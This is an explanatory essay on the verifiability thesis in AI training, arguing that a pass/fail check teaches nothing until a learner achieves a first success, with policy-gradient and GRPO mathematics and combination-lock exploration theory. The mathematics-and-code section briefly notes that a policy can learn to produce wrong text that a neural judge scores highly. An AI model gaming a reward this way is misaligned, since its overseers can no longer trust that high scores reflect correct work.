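# Verifiable tasks and the need for a first success

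## What is claimed about verifiable tasks, and what does the claim leave out?

The verifiability thesis is the claim that the easier a task's results are to check automatically, the sooner and more easily artificial intelligence (AI) learns the task. People often use it to explain why AI systems advanced quickly in mathematics and programming, where a computer can compare an answer with a key or run a program against tests, but more slowly in strategy or creative writing, where no such check is available. Its two best-known statements, both from 2025, are by the AI researcher Jason Wei and by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of the AI company OpenAI.

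The main objection to the thesis is that a pass-or-fail check gives a learner nothing to build on until some attempt passes. If that is right, it is not enough for a task to be easy to check, because the learner must also be able to achieve a first success.

### Reinforcement learning and the automatic check

Both statements concern reinforcement learning, a family of training methods in which a learner attempts a task, receives a score (the reward) for each attempt, and shifts towards the kind of attempt that scored well. The learner's current rule for producing attempts is its policy. One can treat the policy as a probability distribution over possible attempts, some likely and others very unlikely.

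Karpathy describes one version of the procedure in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a tutorial on teaching a small neural network to play the video game Pong. The network starts with random settings, so its paddle moves up and down aimlessly. It plays 100 games and wins, say, 12. Training then makes every move in the 12 wins slightly more likely and every move in the 88 losses slightly less likely, and the network plays another 100 games. Karpathy called this method "a fancy form of guess-and-check". After about 200,000 games over three nights on a laptop, his network was slightly better than the opponent built into the game.

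A language model's attempt is a piece of text, such as a solution to a problem or a computer program. The base model is the language model before reinforcement learning on the task, and it has usually already learned a great deal from ordinary text. A verifier is an automatic procedure that takes an attempt and returns a verdict or score. RLHF Book's *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, a lecture on training methods, gives two simple examples. The model receives a reward of 1 if it answers 77 when asked for the sum of all primes below 20. It also receives a reward of 1 if it is asked for a function that computes Fibonacci numbers and the function returns 55 for the tenth.

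The notation is light. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) writes the verifier as a function V(q, o), equal to 1 when the output o solves the question q and 0 when it does not. The success probability p is the chance that one attempt by a given policy passes:

p(q) = Pr[V(q, o) = 1], with o drawn from the policy.

With a pass/fail reward, the average reward on a question is exactly this number, so training aims to push p up. A companion quantity is pass@k, which *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) defines as the probability that at least one of k independent attempts is correct. Since all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k,

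pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A policy with a success probability of p = 0.01 per try has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 tries. If p is one in a million, that chance is about 0.01%.

The initial value of p depends heavily on the learner. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel considers the easiest possible case, an answer one token long (a token is a word or a piece of one). An untrained model picks at random from its whole vocabulary, so p is about 1 in 100,000. A base model trained on a large amount of English text will correctly finish the sentence "The sky is" far more often than that, even before any reinforcement learning.

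### Wei's law and Karpathy's version

In the July 2025 post *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei begins by observing that some tasks, such as sudoku, are much easier to check than to do. Others, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, take about as much work to check as to do. Some are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years. Wei adds that people can make a task easier to check by preparing in advance, for example by writing an answer key for a mathematics problem or a good set of tests for a programming problem.

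From this he draws what he calls "verifier's law". The ease of training AI on a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and AI will solve every task that is "possible to solve and easy to verify". He breaks verifiability down into five properties:

- Objective truth: everyone agrees which solutions are good.
- Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- Scale: many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
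- Low noise: the verdict tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
- Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to a single problem from worse to better.

His reason is that a neural network can learn a lot from a task with these properties, because it can make a great many small adjustments and "each step has a lot of signal". His main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and improves on the best. It tackled problems like finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of unit size.

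Karpathy's *Verifiability* (November 2025) makes a similar argument from the history of computing. Programs that people wrote by hand automated work that someone could specify step by step, such as typing and bookkeeping. Neural networks automate work that someone can verify, because training can search for a program that does well on the check. Karpathy writes that the environment has to be resettable (the learner can start a new attempt), efficient (it can make many attempts) and rewardable (an automatic process can reward any attempt) for this to work. He judges a task by how far an AI can "practice" it. In his account, verifiable tasks "progress rapidly", possibly past the best human experts, while creative and strategic tasks lag because progress on them has to come from generalization or from weaker methods such as imitation.

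The lists overlap a good deal. Karpathy's efficiency criterion covers Wei's speed and scale, and a rewardable task needs something like Wei's objective truth. Only Karpathy mentions resetting, and only Wei asks for a graded score. Neither list includes the chance that an attempt succeeds.

### Two claims under one name

Verifier's law contains two claims, and different evidence bears on each. The first is that AI will eventually solve every task that is solvable and easy to check. The second is that the easier a task is to check, the sooner and more easily AI learns it.

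The claim about eventual success is hard to test, since a defender can answer any unsolved problem with "not yet". In a later version of the post, which renames the law "verifier's rule", Wei compares it with P = NP, the open question of whether every problem with quickly checkable solutions can also be solved quickly, and writes that the rule does not specify how long AI would take. Both versions also forecast that AI will solve any solvable problem with all five properties "in the next few years". This time limit makes the forecast riskier than the rule, and more useful.

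People rely on the claim about order when they predict which jobs or sciences AI will change first. Karpathy states it strongly, calling verifiability the "most predictive feature" of a task. A more cautious version would compare only tasks of similar difficulty. That version is easy to believe, but it isn't enough on its own to make a forecast, because real tasks also differ in difficulty. For verifiability to be the best predictor, those differences would have to matter less than differences in verifiability.

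### Mathematics and code

Much of the thesis holds for these two fields, where checks are easy to run and hard to fool. When the score comes from a second neural network trained to judge answers, a policy can learn to produce wrong text that the judge rates highly. *Beyond Surface Alignment* cites this problem as the reason for using fixed rules instead, and *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) credits the reliability of exact checks for strong results in reasoning and programming. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) makes the stronger claim that where the verifier is sound, months of training have brought performance close to superhuman levels.

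Models are also uneven in the way the thesis sets out to explain. In an April 2026 talk, transcribed in Sequoia Capital's *Andrej Karpathy* (2026), Karpathy said that models perform best in mathematics, code and neighbouring areas and are rough elsewhere. His example was a leading model of the time that could restructure a 100,000-line program but advised him to walk to a car wash 50 metres away, even though he was going there to wash his car.

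It is less clear how much of this pattern comes from verifiability. Wei supports his law by noting that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. But he also says that hard-to-verify benchmarks would struggle to become popular. That leaves few of them for comparison, so the record is weak evidence about the order in which AI solves tasks.

Karpathy no longer treats checkability as the whole explanation. In the Sequoia Capital talk, he attributed the pattern to some combination of "verifiable" and "labs care". He recalled that chess play improved a lot between two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and attributed this to a large amount of chess data in the later model's training text. This is an anecdote based on something he had read online. If he is right, it is a problem for the thesis, because chess was as easy to check before the improvement as after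 it. He also said that almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent, even writing, if a panel of language models acts as the judge. The more this is true, the less checkability can explain why AI learns some tasks earlier than others.

Base models have also been trained on an enormous amount of text about mathematics and code. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) reports that, according to several recent studies, training with verifiable rewards mainly amplifies behaviour already present in the base model. If so, the best-known successes come from tasks on which p was above zero from the start. They show that a good check is very valuable in that situation, but not how valuable it is when p is practically zero.

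### Two locks

A combination lock with three digits and one with twelve score the same on Wei's five properties. To check a code on either lock, you pull the shackle. Everyone agrees whether the lock is open, the test takes a second, the result isn't noisy, and with enough copies of the lock many people could test codes at once. Neither lock gives any hint that a code is close. The locks also score the same on Karpathy's three properties, since anyone can reset either lock and try again, equally fast on both.

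The three-digit lock has a thousand possible combinations, and the twelve-digit lock has a trillion. At one try per second, trying every combination would take about 17 minutes on the first lock and about 32,000 years on the second.

The locks differ in reachability, which is whether a given learner, with a set budget of attempts, can expect at least one success. Reachability depends on both the task and the learner. A program that could test a million codes a second on a simulated lock would try every twelve-digit code in under 12 days, so the twelve-digit lock is reachable for that program but not for a patient human.

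A defender of the thesis can fairly reply that locks are a peculiar case. A lock's code is arbitrary, so there is nothing to learn about it except the code itself, whereas a mathematics problem has structure that a well-prepared learner can use. This difference greatly affects how often the difficulty comes up in practice. But the learner then succeeds because of its preparation and the problem's structure, and the check is no more helpful than it was on the lock. *The Novelty Bottleneck*, a 2026 paper on human effort in AI-assisted work, likewise points out that in such work, being able to tell whether an output is correct does not tell anyone what the correct output is.

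OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018), about a notoriously difficult video game, divides reinforcement learning into two problems: finding a sequence of actions that leads to a reward, and remembering that sequence and generalizing from it. A verifier helps with the second problem by marking which attempts are worth remembering, but it helps with the first only by recognizing a success once the learner has produced one.

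### How close Wei comes to the missing condition

Wei's wording partly allows for this, since the law covers only tasks that are "possible to solve". That phrase could mean that a solution exists, in which case the twelve-digit lock qualifies, and so does a hundred-digit lock, which no computer could open by guessing. It could also mean that the learner in question can find a solution with the attempts it has, in which case the locks are no longer a counterexample. But then whether the law covers a task depends mostly on whether the learner can find a solution, and the five properties don't help anyone judge that.

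The fifth property, continuous reward, comes closer because a graded score can give partial credit, rising with progress before the task is fully solved. Suppose the twelve-digit lock clicked each time a digit was right. Ten tries per digit would then be enough, or 120 in all instead of a trillion. So a verifier can sometimes bring a task within reach, if it registers progress and the learner can make some. Wei, however, does not treat the property as essential. He notes that most benchmarks lack it because they mark each solution only as correct or incorrect, but that one can still get a continuous reward by averaging pass/fail results over many examples.

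That remark works for some purposes. If one policy solves 50 of 200 problems and another solves 60, their averages are 0.25 and 0.30, a graded score that shows which policy is better. But Wei's fifth property was about ranking many solutions to a single problem, and the average ranks policies across many problems. On any one problem, a nearly correct solution and a blank page still both score 0.

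Nor does averaging help when there is nothing to average. If r₁, …, rₙ are the rewards for n attempts and every attempt fails, then

(r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n = (0 + 0 + … + 0) / n = 0,

however large n is. Two policies that both fail every time get the same average, even if one of them is much nearer to a solution. Mixing in easier problems lifts the average above zero, but the lift comes entirely from the easier problems, and whether practice on them carries over to the hard ones is a separate question. People who run this kind of training allow for the problem already: *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (2026) describes methods that keep only those prompts on which the model's attempts do not all receive the same reward.

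Wei acknowledges the need for a first success in *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, another post on his website. He recommends that a learner begin by imitating others' successful attempts, "to bootstrap to nonzero pass rate initially", and only then learn from its own. Karpathy wrote in his 2016 tutorial that the learner "must accidentally stumble into rewarding situations at least once", and ideally often, before its policy begins to shift. Efficiency is the closest item to this in Karpathy's 2025 list, because more attempts mean a better chance that one of them passes. But even someone who worked a thousand times faster would still need up to 32 years to open the twelve-digit lock.

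## Why does a check teach nothing while every attempt fails?

Reinforcement learning improves a policy by adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside the network that determine how likely each attempt is. Let π(o) be the probability that the policy produces attempt o, and r(o) the reward for it: 1 for a pass, 0 for a failure. The success probability is then a sum over all possible attempts:

p = Σ π(o) · r(o).

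Training needs to know which way to adjust the parameters so that p goes up. That direction is the gradient of p, written ∇p. The check stays the same while the policy changes, so only π(o) has a gradient. A standard identity from calculus, ∇π(o) = π(o) · ∇log π(o), turns the sum into

∇p = Σ π(o) · r(o) · ∇log π(o).

Here ∇log π(o) is the adjustment that makes attempt o more likely. Nobody can list every possible attempt, so training draws n of them from the policy and takes the average:

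estimate of ∇p = (1/n) · [r₁ ∇log π(o₁) + … + rₙ ∇log π(oₙ)].

In the policy-gradient formula, each attempt contributes a direction, and its reward multiplies that direction. If all attempts fail, every direction is multiplied by 0 and the parameters don't change. The speed, cost and accuracy of the check do not appear in the formula.

The gradient estimate is zero because every sampled attempt failed. The true gradient is usually not zero while the success probability p is above zero, but it is very small. *Delightful Policy Gradient under Distributed Friction* (Osband, 2026) works through a simple case in which the policy picks one of K options and only one is right. The true gradient equals p times the direction towards the right option. If p is one in a million, even a learner that could compute the exact gradient would get an update scaled down by a factor of a million.

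### Groups in which every attempt scores the same

Most current systems for training language models on checkable tasks use a relative score instead of the raw reward. The best-known method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The policy makes a group of G attempts at the same problem, and each attempt gets an "advantage":

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

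The advantage replaces the reward in the policy-gradient formula. Attempts that beat the group's average become more likely, and the others become less likely. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) derives the advantages for pass/fail rewards in its appendix. In a group of G attempts with k passes, each pass gets √((G − k)/k) and each failure gets −√(k/(G − k)). A single pass in a group of 16 therefore gets about +3.87, and each of the 15 failures gets about −0.26.

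If all 16 attempts fail, the average reward is 0, so every numerator is 0 − 0 = 0. The standard deviation is also 0, but programmers add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero, so every advantage is 0. The same thing happens when all 16 pass, since 1 − 1 is also 0. Some versions of GRPO add a term that keeps the policy close to its starting point. This term can still change the parameters, but it contains no information about the task.

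If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of G attempts produces no update is p^G + (1 − p)^G. For groups of 16, that is about 0.003% at p = 0.5, 85% at p = 0.01 and 99.998% at p = one in a million. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) points out that the method can still be correct on average. An estimate can be exactly zero in most groups and still have the right average over many of them.

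Groups in which every attempt fails are common. *Knapsack RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on 256 problems per step, with eight attempts at each. The share of problems on which all eight attempts failed peaked near 95% early in training and later fell to around 20%. In *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025), which used groups of 16 attempts, the share was nearly 45% early on and still about 35% at the end.

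The first of these runs started learning because some problems did produce mixed results. All problems share the same parameters, so practice on one can raise p on another. A problem whose attempts all fail contributes no update, but the whole run stalls only if every problem is like that. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a strong negative correlation (r = −0.86) between the share of problems on which every attempt failed and a model's relative performance across training checkpoints. That fits the mechanism but does not establish it, since a better model would fail fewer problems anyway.

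Choosing problems better can reduce wasted attempts. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) studies ways to do this, and notes that no selection method can create a gradient on a problem with p = 0. Selection can only move attempts to problems where a gradient exists.

### How long the first success takes

If attempts are independent and each passes with probability p, the first pass takes 1/p attempts on average. When p is one in a million, that average is a million attempts, but the pass@k formula gives only a 63% chance of at least one pass in that many. A 95% chance requires about three million attempts.

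In groups of 16, the chance that a given group contains a pass is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^16 ≈ 16 × 0.000001 = 0.000016,

so on average it takes about 62,500 groups before one contains a success. Larger groups do not get around this. When p is tiny, doubling the group size doubles the chance per group and also doubles the cost of each group.

Whether 62,500 groups is too many depends on how the training data are arranged. If every step included 256 equally hard problems, one of them would be solved after about 244 steps, which is feasible. But a single problem that appears once per pass through the data would need 62,500 passes.

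GRPO needs a failure as well as a pass. Li and colleagues show that the average number of attempts until both have appeared is 1/p + 1/(1 − p) − 1, where p is the chance that an attempt passes. That gives 3 attempts at p = 0.5 and about 100 at p = 0.01. To have a 90% chance of producing both at p = 0.01, the policy needs 229 attempts. They also had a model make 256 attempts at each of 1,000 mathematics problems, and found that the usual eight attempts are enough only for problems with p between about 0.1 and 0.9. They had to leave out the problems that the model never solved, because 256 attempts were too few to estimate how many it would need.

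### A run that stayed at zero

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reports a training run whose reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps. The verifier was exact, but the task was far too hard for the base model. Every attempt in every group failed, so GRPO had no differences in reward to learn from. Verma then switched to an easier starting task that could lead to harder ones, and the reward began to rise.

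A flat line can't distinguish an impossible task from a very unlikely one, so it isn't enough to support Verma's conclusion that the original set-up could not learn the task "even in principle". Suppose each step had contained 64 attempts, for 9,984 failures in all. A task with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success per attempt would have produced the same flat line about 90% of the time.

A reward of zero can also result from a length limit that is too low. In another of Verma's runs, on an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown, the program cut off every attempt at 256 tokens, before the model had finished its answer. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, only about 3% of attempts were cut off, and the reward reached 2.96 out of roughly 3. The success probability depends on the set-up, including the length limit and the code that extracts the answer, as well as on the model's ability.

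People can also mistake a working run for a failing one. Verma nearly stopped training a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics because about 70% of the steps showed zero reward. But the average reward on the mixed steps was 0.48, and the model was learning steadily.

### How much information a verdict carries

Information theory leads to a similar conclusion without assuming any particular training method. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes/no question. If a learner already expects to pass with probability p, a pass/fail verdict gives it on average

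H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

The entropy of a pass/fail verdict is an upper limit on what the learner can learn about the task from it. It is 1 bit when the probability of passing, p, is 0.5, and falls towards zero as either outcome becomes certain.

| Success probability p | Average attempts to a first pass | Average groups of 16 until one contains a pass | Most information per verdict (bits) |
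|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 6.7 | 0.08 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | about 625 | 0.0015 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | about 62,500 | 0.00002 |

Dwarkesh uses this limit to compare reinforcement learning with supervised learning, in which the learner sees the correct answer. If the learner had given that answer probability p, seeing it provides −log₂ p bits. When p is one in a million, that is about 20 bits, more than 900,000 times what a pass/fail verdict provides on average.

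A pass gives far more information than a failure. If the chance of passing is one in a million, a pass gives about 20 bits and a failure about 0.0000014. The failure still rules something out, but the policy gradient with 0/1 rewards doesn't use even that small amount of information.

Dwarkesh adds that p should be plotted on a logarithmic scale. He assumes, from the power laws that describe how models improve with computing power, that going from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 takes about as much computing power as going from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. On that assumption, a verdict carries almost no information for most of the way from a random policy to a good one. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* compares the information available per token. A model can gain up to 16 bits from each token early in ordinary text training, while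 in reinforcement learning it may get only a single verdict for an attempt thousands of tokens long.

Reinforcement learning works very well for language models, even though these arguments seem to predict that it should hardly work. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) notes that strong gains can appear in as few as ten training steps. Its explanation is that the few bits in a verdict are all about succeeding at the task, whereas most of the bits in ordinary text training are about predicting words that don't matter for it. This is a good reply to the claim that the bit counts show reinforcement learning is always inefficient. But reinforcement learning still needs a first success, and the essay agrees with Dwarkesh that ordinary training must first bring the pass rate to a non-trivial level.

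### Can a policy learn from failures alone?

In Karpathy's Pong program, training made the moves in lost games less likely, so failures did change the policy. The zero-update result depends on failures scoring 0, or on the method subtracting the group's average. Suppose instead that a failure scores −1, a pass scores 0, and nothing is subtracted. If all n attempts fail, the update is

−(1/n) · [∇log π(o₁) + … + ∇log π(oₙ)],

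which is generally not zero. It makes the sampled attempts less likely, and the probability they lose goes to other attempts, nearly all of them also wrong.

This amounts to elimination. On the three-digit lock, ruling out one wrong code raises the chance that the next guess is right from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 999. A learner that never repeated a failed code would need about 500 tries on average instead of 1,000. Halving the number of tries helps, but the twelve-digit lock would still take about 500 billion.

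The penalty also doesn't speed up learning on average in the policy gradient. Probabilities add up to 1, so the average of ∇log π(o) over the policy's own attempts is zero. Subtracting 1 from every reward therefore leaves the expected update unchanged. The policy gets many small updates that mostly cancel out, in place of a rare large one.

Elimination becomes more useful as the policy improves. In Osband's case with K options, if all are equally likely, the push away from a wrong option aligns with the direction towards the right one by only 1/(K − 1), where 1 is perfect alignment. With a million options, that is almost zero. Osband shows that the alignment is substantial once the policy strongly favours the right option, because the probability has few other places to go.

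Unlike the options in a list, a language model's answers all depend on the same parameters, so making one wrong answer less likely also changes the probability of similar answers. This could eliminate many similar mistakes at once, or it could suppress a correct answer that resembles a wrong one. The verifier's verdicts cannot determine which happens while they are all the same.

GRPO normally doesn't allow even this kind of learning. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) splits GRPO's updates into a positive part, from attempts that score above the group's average, and a negative part, from attempts that score below it. When all attempts score the same, both parts are zero. Giving every failure a score of −1 doesn't change this, because the average is then −1 too.

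Two 2025 papers change the method so that groups with only failures contribute to the update. *NGRPO* adds an imaginary attempt with the maximum reward to each group before computing the advantages. In a group of eight failures, each then gets an advantage of about −0.33 instead of 0. The drawback is that when one attempt in eight passes, its advantage drops from 2.47 to 1.76, while the penalty on each failure grows from −0.35 to −0.50. *Don't Waste Mistakes* instead weights the failures by the model's confidence in them. The update can then treat two failures differently, but the difference comes from the model's own probabilities and not from the check.

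Better scores from such methods would show that failures are useful alongside successes, but not that failures alone can start learning. In the *Don't Waste Mistakes* run, more than half of the groups contained at least one correct answer even early in training.

### One success may not be enough

Suppose a policy with a one-in-a-million chance of success finally succeeds, and the resulting update makes success ten times as likely. That would be a very large effect for one update, but the chance of success would still be only 1 in 100,000. At 16 attempts per group, the next success would be, on average, 6,250 groups away. In the meantime, updates from other problems keep changing the same parameters and may undo the gain.

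A single success also gives a noisy update. The attempt may contain one good idea and several irrelevant habits, and the update makes all of them more likely. With several successes, the irrelevant parts tend to average out. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* derives how the signal-to-noise ratio of a GRPO update grows with the number of successes. If successful and failed attempts are equally noisy, the ratio for a group of 16 is about twice as high with eight successes as with one.

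Osband tested how many successes a learner needs by inserting correct attempts into its training. A small network had to output a sequence of five symbols in reverse order. Only a perfect answer earned a positive reward, and partly correct answers earned a penalty. Training lasted 1,000 steps with 100 attempts each. Two standard methods made no meaningful progress when one attempt in 1,000 was an inserted correct answer, or about 100 in the whole run. Both needed about one in 100. One of the methods was PPO, which in this experiment was closely related to GRPO.

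Osband's own method did learn at one in 1,000. It gives more weight to successful attempts that were unlikely under the policy, and less to unlikely attempts that fail. The number of successes needed therefore depends partly on the update rule. This task is harsher than an ordinary pass/fail task because it penalizes partial progress, which drives the policy away from nearly correct answers. The exact rates also may not carry over to large models.

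Osband acknowledges that when rare successes get extra weight, a verifier's mistakes get it too, because they look just like real successes. This matters most when the success rate p is tiny. If p is one in a million and the verifier wrongly passes one bad attempt in 100,000, false successes outnumber real ones by ten to one. Those false successes can then determine what the policy learns, even though the same error rate would be harmless at p = 0.5.

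Other methods make more use of the few successes that occur. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) studies robots that succeed in only 2–5% of episodes early in training. Its method stores the successful episodes separately and draws a fifth of each training batch from them, so that they are not too rare in the training data. The store initially contains prior demonstrations, from humans or other sources, so it is never empty.

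In *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replay the beginning of a successful attempt when only one or two of eight attempts at a problem pass. The policy continues from there, which brings the pass rate closer to 50%. They also give the policy a handicap on problems it mostly solves. On a software-repair benchmark, a 14-billion-parameter model trained this way took 170 steps to reach the level that ordinary training reached after 300. But when all eight attempts fail, there is no successful beginning to replay, so they discard the group.

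Even when many attempts succeed, they may not include a rare correct method. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) considers problems with both common and rare correct solutions. Suppose that half of all attempts pass, but only one in 100 uses a particular rare method. By the paper's formula, about 92% of groups of eight attempts produce an update but contain no example of that method. Such updates can make the rare method less likely even while the overall success probability rises. A verifier that only marks answers as right or wrong gives no extra reward for keeping the rare method.

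## What do combination locks show about the gap between checking and finding?

Combination locks like the three-digit and twelve-digit ones are a standard model problem in reinforcement learning theory. In the general version, the learner makes H choices in a row, each from the same A actions, and only one exact sequence earns a reward of 1. There are A^H possible sequences, so a random attempt succeeds with probability

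p = 1/A^H.

Checking whether the lock has opened takes the same work however long the lock is. An extra step adds one action to each attempt but multiplies the number of possible sequences by the number of actions available at each step. With ten possible actions per step, going from 6 steps to 12 doubles the work of making an attempt and makes a random attempt a million times less likely to succeed.

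Two locks of the same length can differ enormously in difficulty, depending on what the learner sees when it fails and what it knew before it started.

### Two six-digit locks

Suppose the owner of a lock with A = 10 and H = 6 chose its code at random from the million possible codes.

On a blind lock, the learner sees only whether the whole code was right. No learner can open it in fewer than about 500,000 tries on average. The proof is short. Every verdict before the first success is the same, so the learner could write out its whole list of tries in advance. If the list has no repeats, the right code is equally likely to be in any of the million places, and its average place is

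(1 + 2 + … + 1,000,000) / 1,000,000 = 500,000.5.

Repeating a code only delays success. A learner that chooses at random is in effect picking one of these lists at random, so its average can't be lower either.

If the lock also has a display that shows the position of the first wrong digit after each failed try, the learner can keep all the digits before that position and replace the wrong one with a digit it hasn't yet tried there. Each failure rules out one wrong digit at one position. Each of the six positions has nine wrong digits, so the learner can fail at most 6 × 9 = 54 times and opens the lock by the 55th try. On average, it tries 4.5 wrong digits per position, so it fails 27 times and succeeds on the 28th try.

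The final check is identical on both locks, but for any A and H, the blind lock takes (A^H + 1)/2 tries on average, which grows exponentially with its length. The lock with the display takes at most H(A − 1) + 1 tries, which grows linearly.

A defender of the verifiability thesis could count the display as a graded score, which is Wei's fifth property. But this kind of information often comes from the task itself rather than the verifier. Someone who falls off a ledge in a video game knows which jump went wrong, even if the game awards points only at the end of the level.

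### Random exploration doesn't use the display

*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) describes the lock as a chain of states with two actions. The good action moves the learner one state along the chain, and the bad action ends the attempt. Only the last state can give a reward. The learner sees which state it is in, so it always knows where it went wrong, as it would with the display.

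The learner may still fail to use that knowledge. In ε-greedy exploration, a common method, the learner takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. The estimates come from past rewards. Until the first success, every reward is 0, so all the estimates are equal.

If the learner breaks ties at random, each attempt on the six-digit lock is a random code, and the first success takes a million tries on average. With the display, 28 tries would have been enough. If the learner always breaks ties with the same default digit, the first success can take far longer. With ε = 0.1, it picks any other given digit with probability 0.01, so each attempt has a one-in-a-trillion chance of matching a code that doesn't contain the default digit.

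Foster and Rakhlin conclude that ε-greedy needs on the order of 2^H attempts on their two-action chain. They contrast this with problems where each attempt is a single choice, in which ε-greedy is slower than the best methods but still useful.

Whitehead (1991) proved an early result of this kind for Q-learning, a method that keeps a table with a value for every action in every state. If all the values start at zero and only the goal gives a reward, the learner moves at random until it first reaches the goal. Whitehead studied tasks in which each action moves the learner closer to the goal, moves it further away or leaves the distance unchanged. When random moves are more likely to lead away from the goal than towards it, the time to the first success grows exponentially with the greatest possible distance from the goal.

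Even a slight bias away from the goal makes the time for a random search grow exponentially with depth. If 55% of the moves that change the distance to the goal increase it, each extra step of depth multiplies the search time by roughly 0.55/0.45, or 1.22. A hundred extra steps multiply it by about 500 million. Whitehead gave the example of a robot that tries to build an engine by fitting parts together at random, where most moves are useless or undo earlier progress.

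In *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning* (2003), Kakade applied the argument to policy gradients, using a chain adapted from a 1992 paper by Thrun. At each step of the chain, two of the three actions lead away from the goal. If the learner has 20 moves to cover 20 steps, only one sequence in about 3.5 billion succeeds, and until the learner finds it, it estimates the gradient as zero. Kakade pointed out that this is an accurate estimate of the gradient's size but gives the learner no direction.

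### Planned exploration

A small change to the table of values avoids the exponential search. Every entry starts at 1, the highest possible reward, and the learner always takes an action with the highest value. After each step, it replaces that action's entry with the reward received or, if the attempt continues, with the highest value available at the next step.

On a lock that ends each attempt at the first wrong digit, the entry for that digit drops to 0 and the learner never picks it again. The entry for a right digit stays at 1, because the right digit at the next step is also worth 1. Each failure therefore removes one of the 54 wrong digits, so the learner that needed a million tries now needs at most 55.

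This is an example of optimism, the principle of assuming that an untested action is good until there is evidence against it. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, a 2018 paper on optimistic methods, traces the combination lock back at least to Koenig and Simmons (1993). Earlier results had suggested that a learner without prior knowledge needs exponential time on many goal-seeking tasks. In *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Koenig and Simmons proved that a simple change to the initial values or the task's representation removes the problem.

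*The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* describes one such change, which is to penalize the learner for every action. An action then looks worse once the learner has tried it, so untried actions become more attractive. The penalty suits tasks that continue until the learner reaches the goal. It could backfire on a lock that ends the attempt at the first mistake, because the learner would do best by failing at once unless the reward for opening the lock outweighed the penalties.

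Other methods plan their exploration more explicitly. Langford's *Reinforcement Learning on MDPs* explains E3 (Explicit Explore or Exploit), an algorithm by Kearns and Singh. E3 counts a state as known once the learner has tried every action there a set number of times. It then builds two models of the known states, one with the real rewards and one that gives a reward only for leaving those states. If the second model gives a high enough chance of reaching an unknown state, the learner heads for one. Otherwise it uses the first model. Exploration eventually ends because the number of untested actions is limited.

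Langford's *Efficient Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* reports that, for a task with S states and A actions, the number of exploratory actions can grow as A^S under random exploration. E3 needs about S²A, and a later algorithm, Delayed Q-learning, needs about SA, which is the best any algorithm can guarantee. With 6 states and 10 actions, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, random exploration can take a million exploratory actions, while E3 needs 360 and Delayed Q-learning needs 60.

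Planning can work even when the learner can't see its state directly. *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced a "diabolical combination lock", in which the learner must infer its state from noisy, high-dimensional observations. Small rewards also lead it away from the large one. With ten actions and 100 steps, random search has a 1 in 10^100 chance of success per attempt. In experiments reported in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Block MDPs* (2022), two planned-exploration algorithms, HOMER and BRIEE, solved locks of this length.

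But that lock's observations contain the information about its state. On a truly blind lock, each of the million codes is a separate untested option, so optimism means trying them one by one.

A helper can sometimes supply the missing information. Whitehead analysed a critic who watches the learner and occasionally comments on whether its last action was right. The search time grows at most linearly with the number of states, even if the comments are infrequent. *TorsionNet* (2020) considers a series of two-action locks, each one step longer than the last. A random explorer needs on the order of 2^T attempts if it starts with the T-step lock, but only about T³, up to logarithmic factors, if it works through the whole series. In both cases the helper must already know something about the solution, because the critic has to recognize a right move and whoever builds the shorter locks has to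 know how the code begins.

### A prior in place of a display

A language model that writes an answer and receives one verdict at the end is much like someone at a blind lock. The text it has written so far gives it no information about the task, because each step only adds the token it chose. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) note in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that this kind of problem is statistically equivalent to one with a single choice per prompt, where the choice is the entire answer. An error message that names the faulty line of a program would be a kind of display, but a plain pass or fail isn't.

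There are also far more possible answers than there are combinations on any physical lock. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible texts of 100 tokens. Blind search is hopeless, so a model that solves such tasks must start with a strong prior, which makes some attempts much more likely than others.

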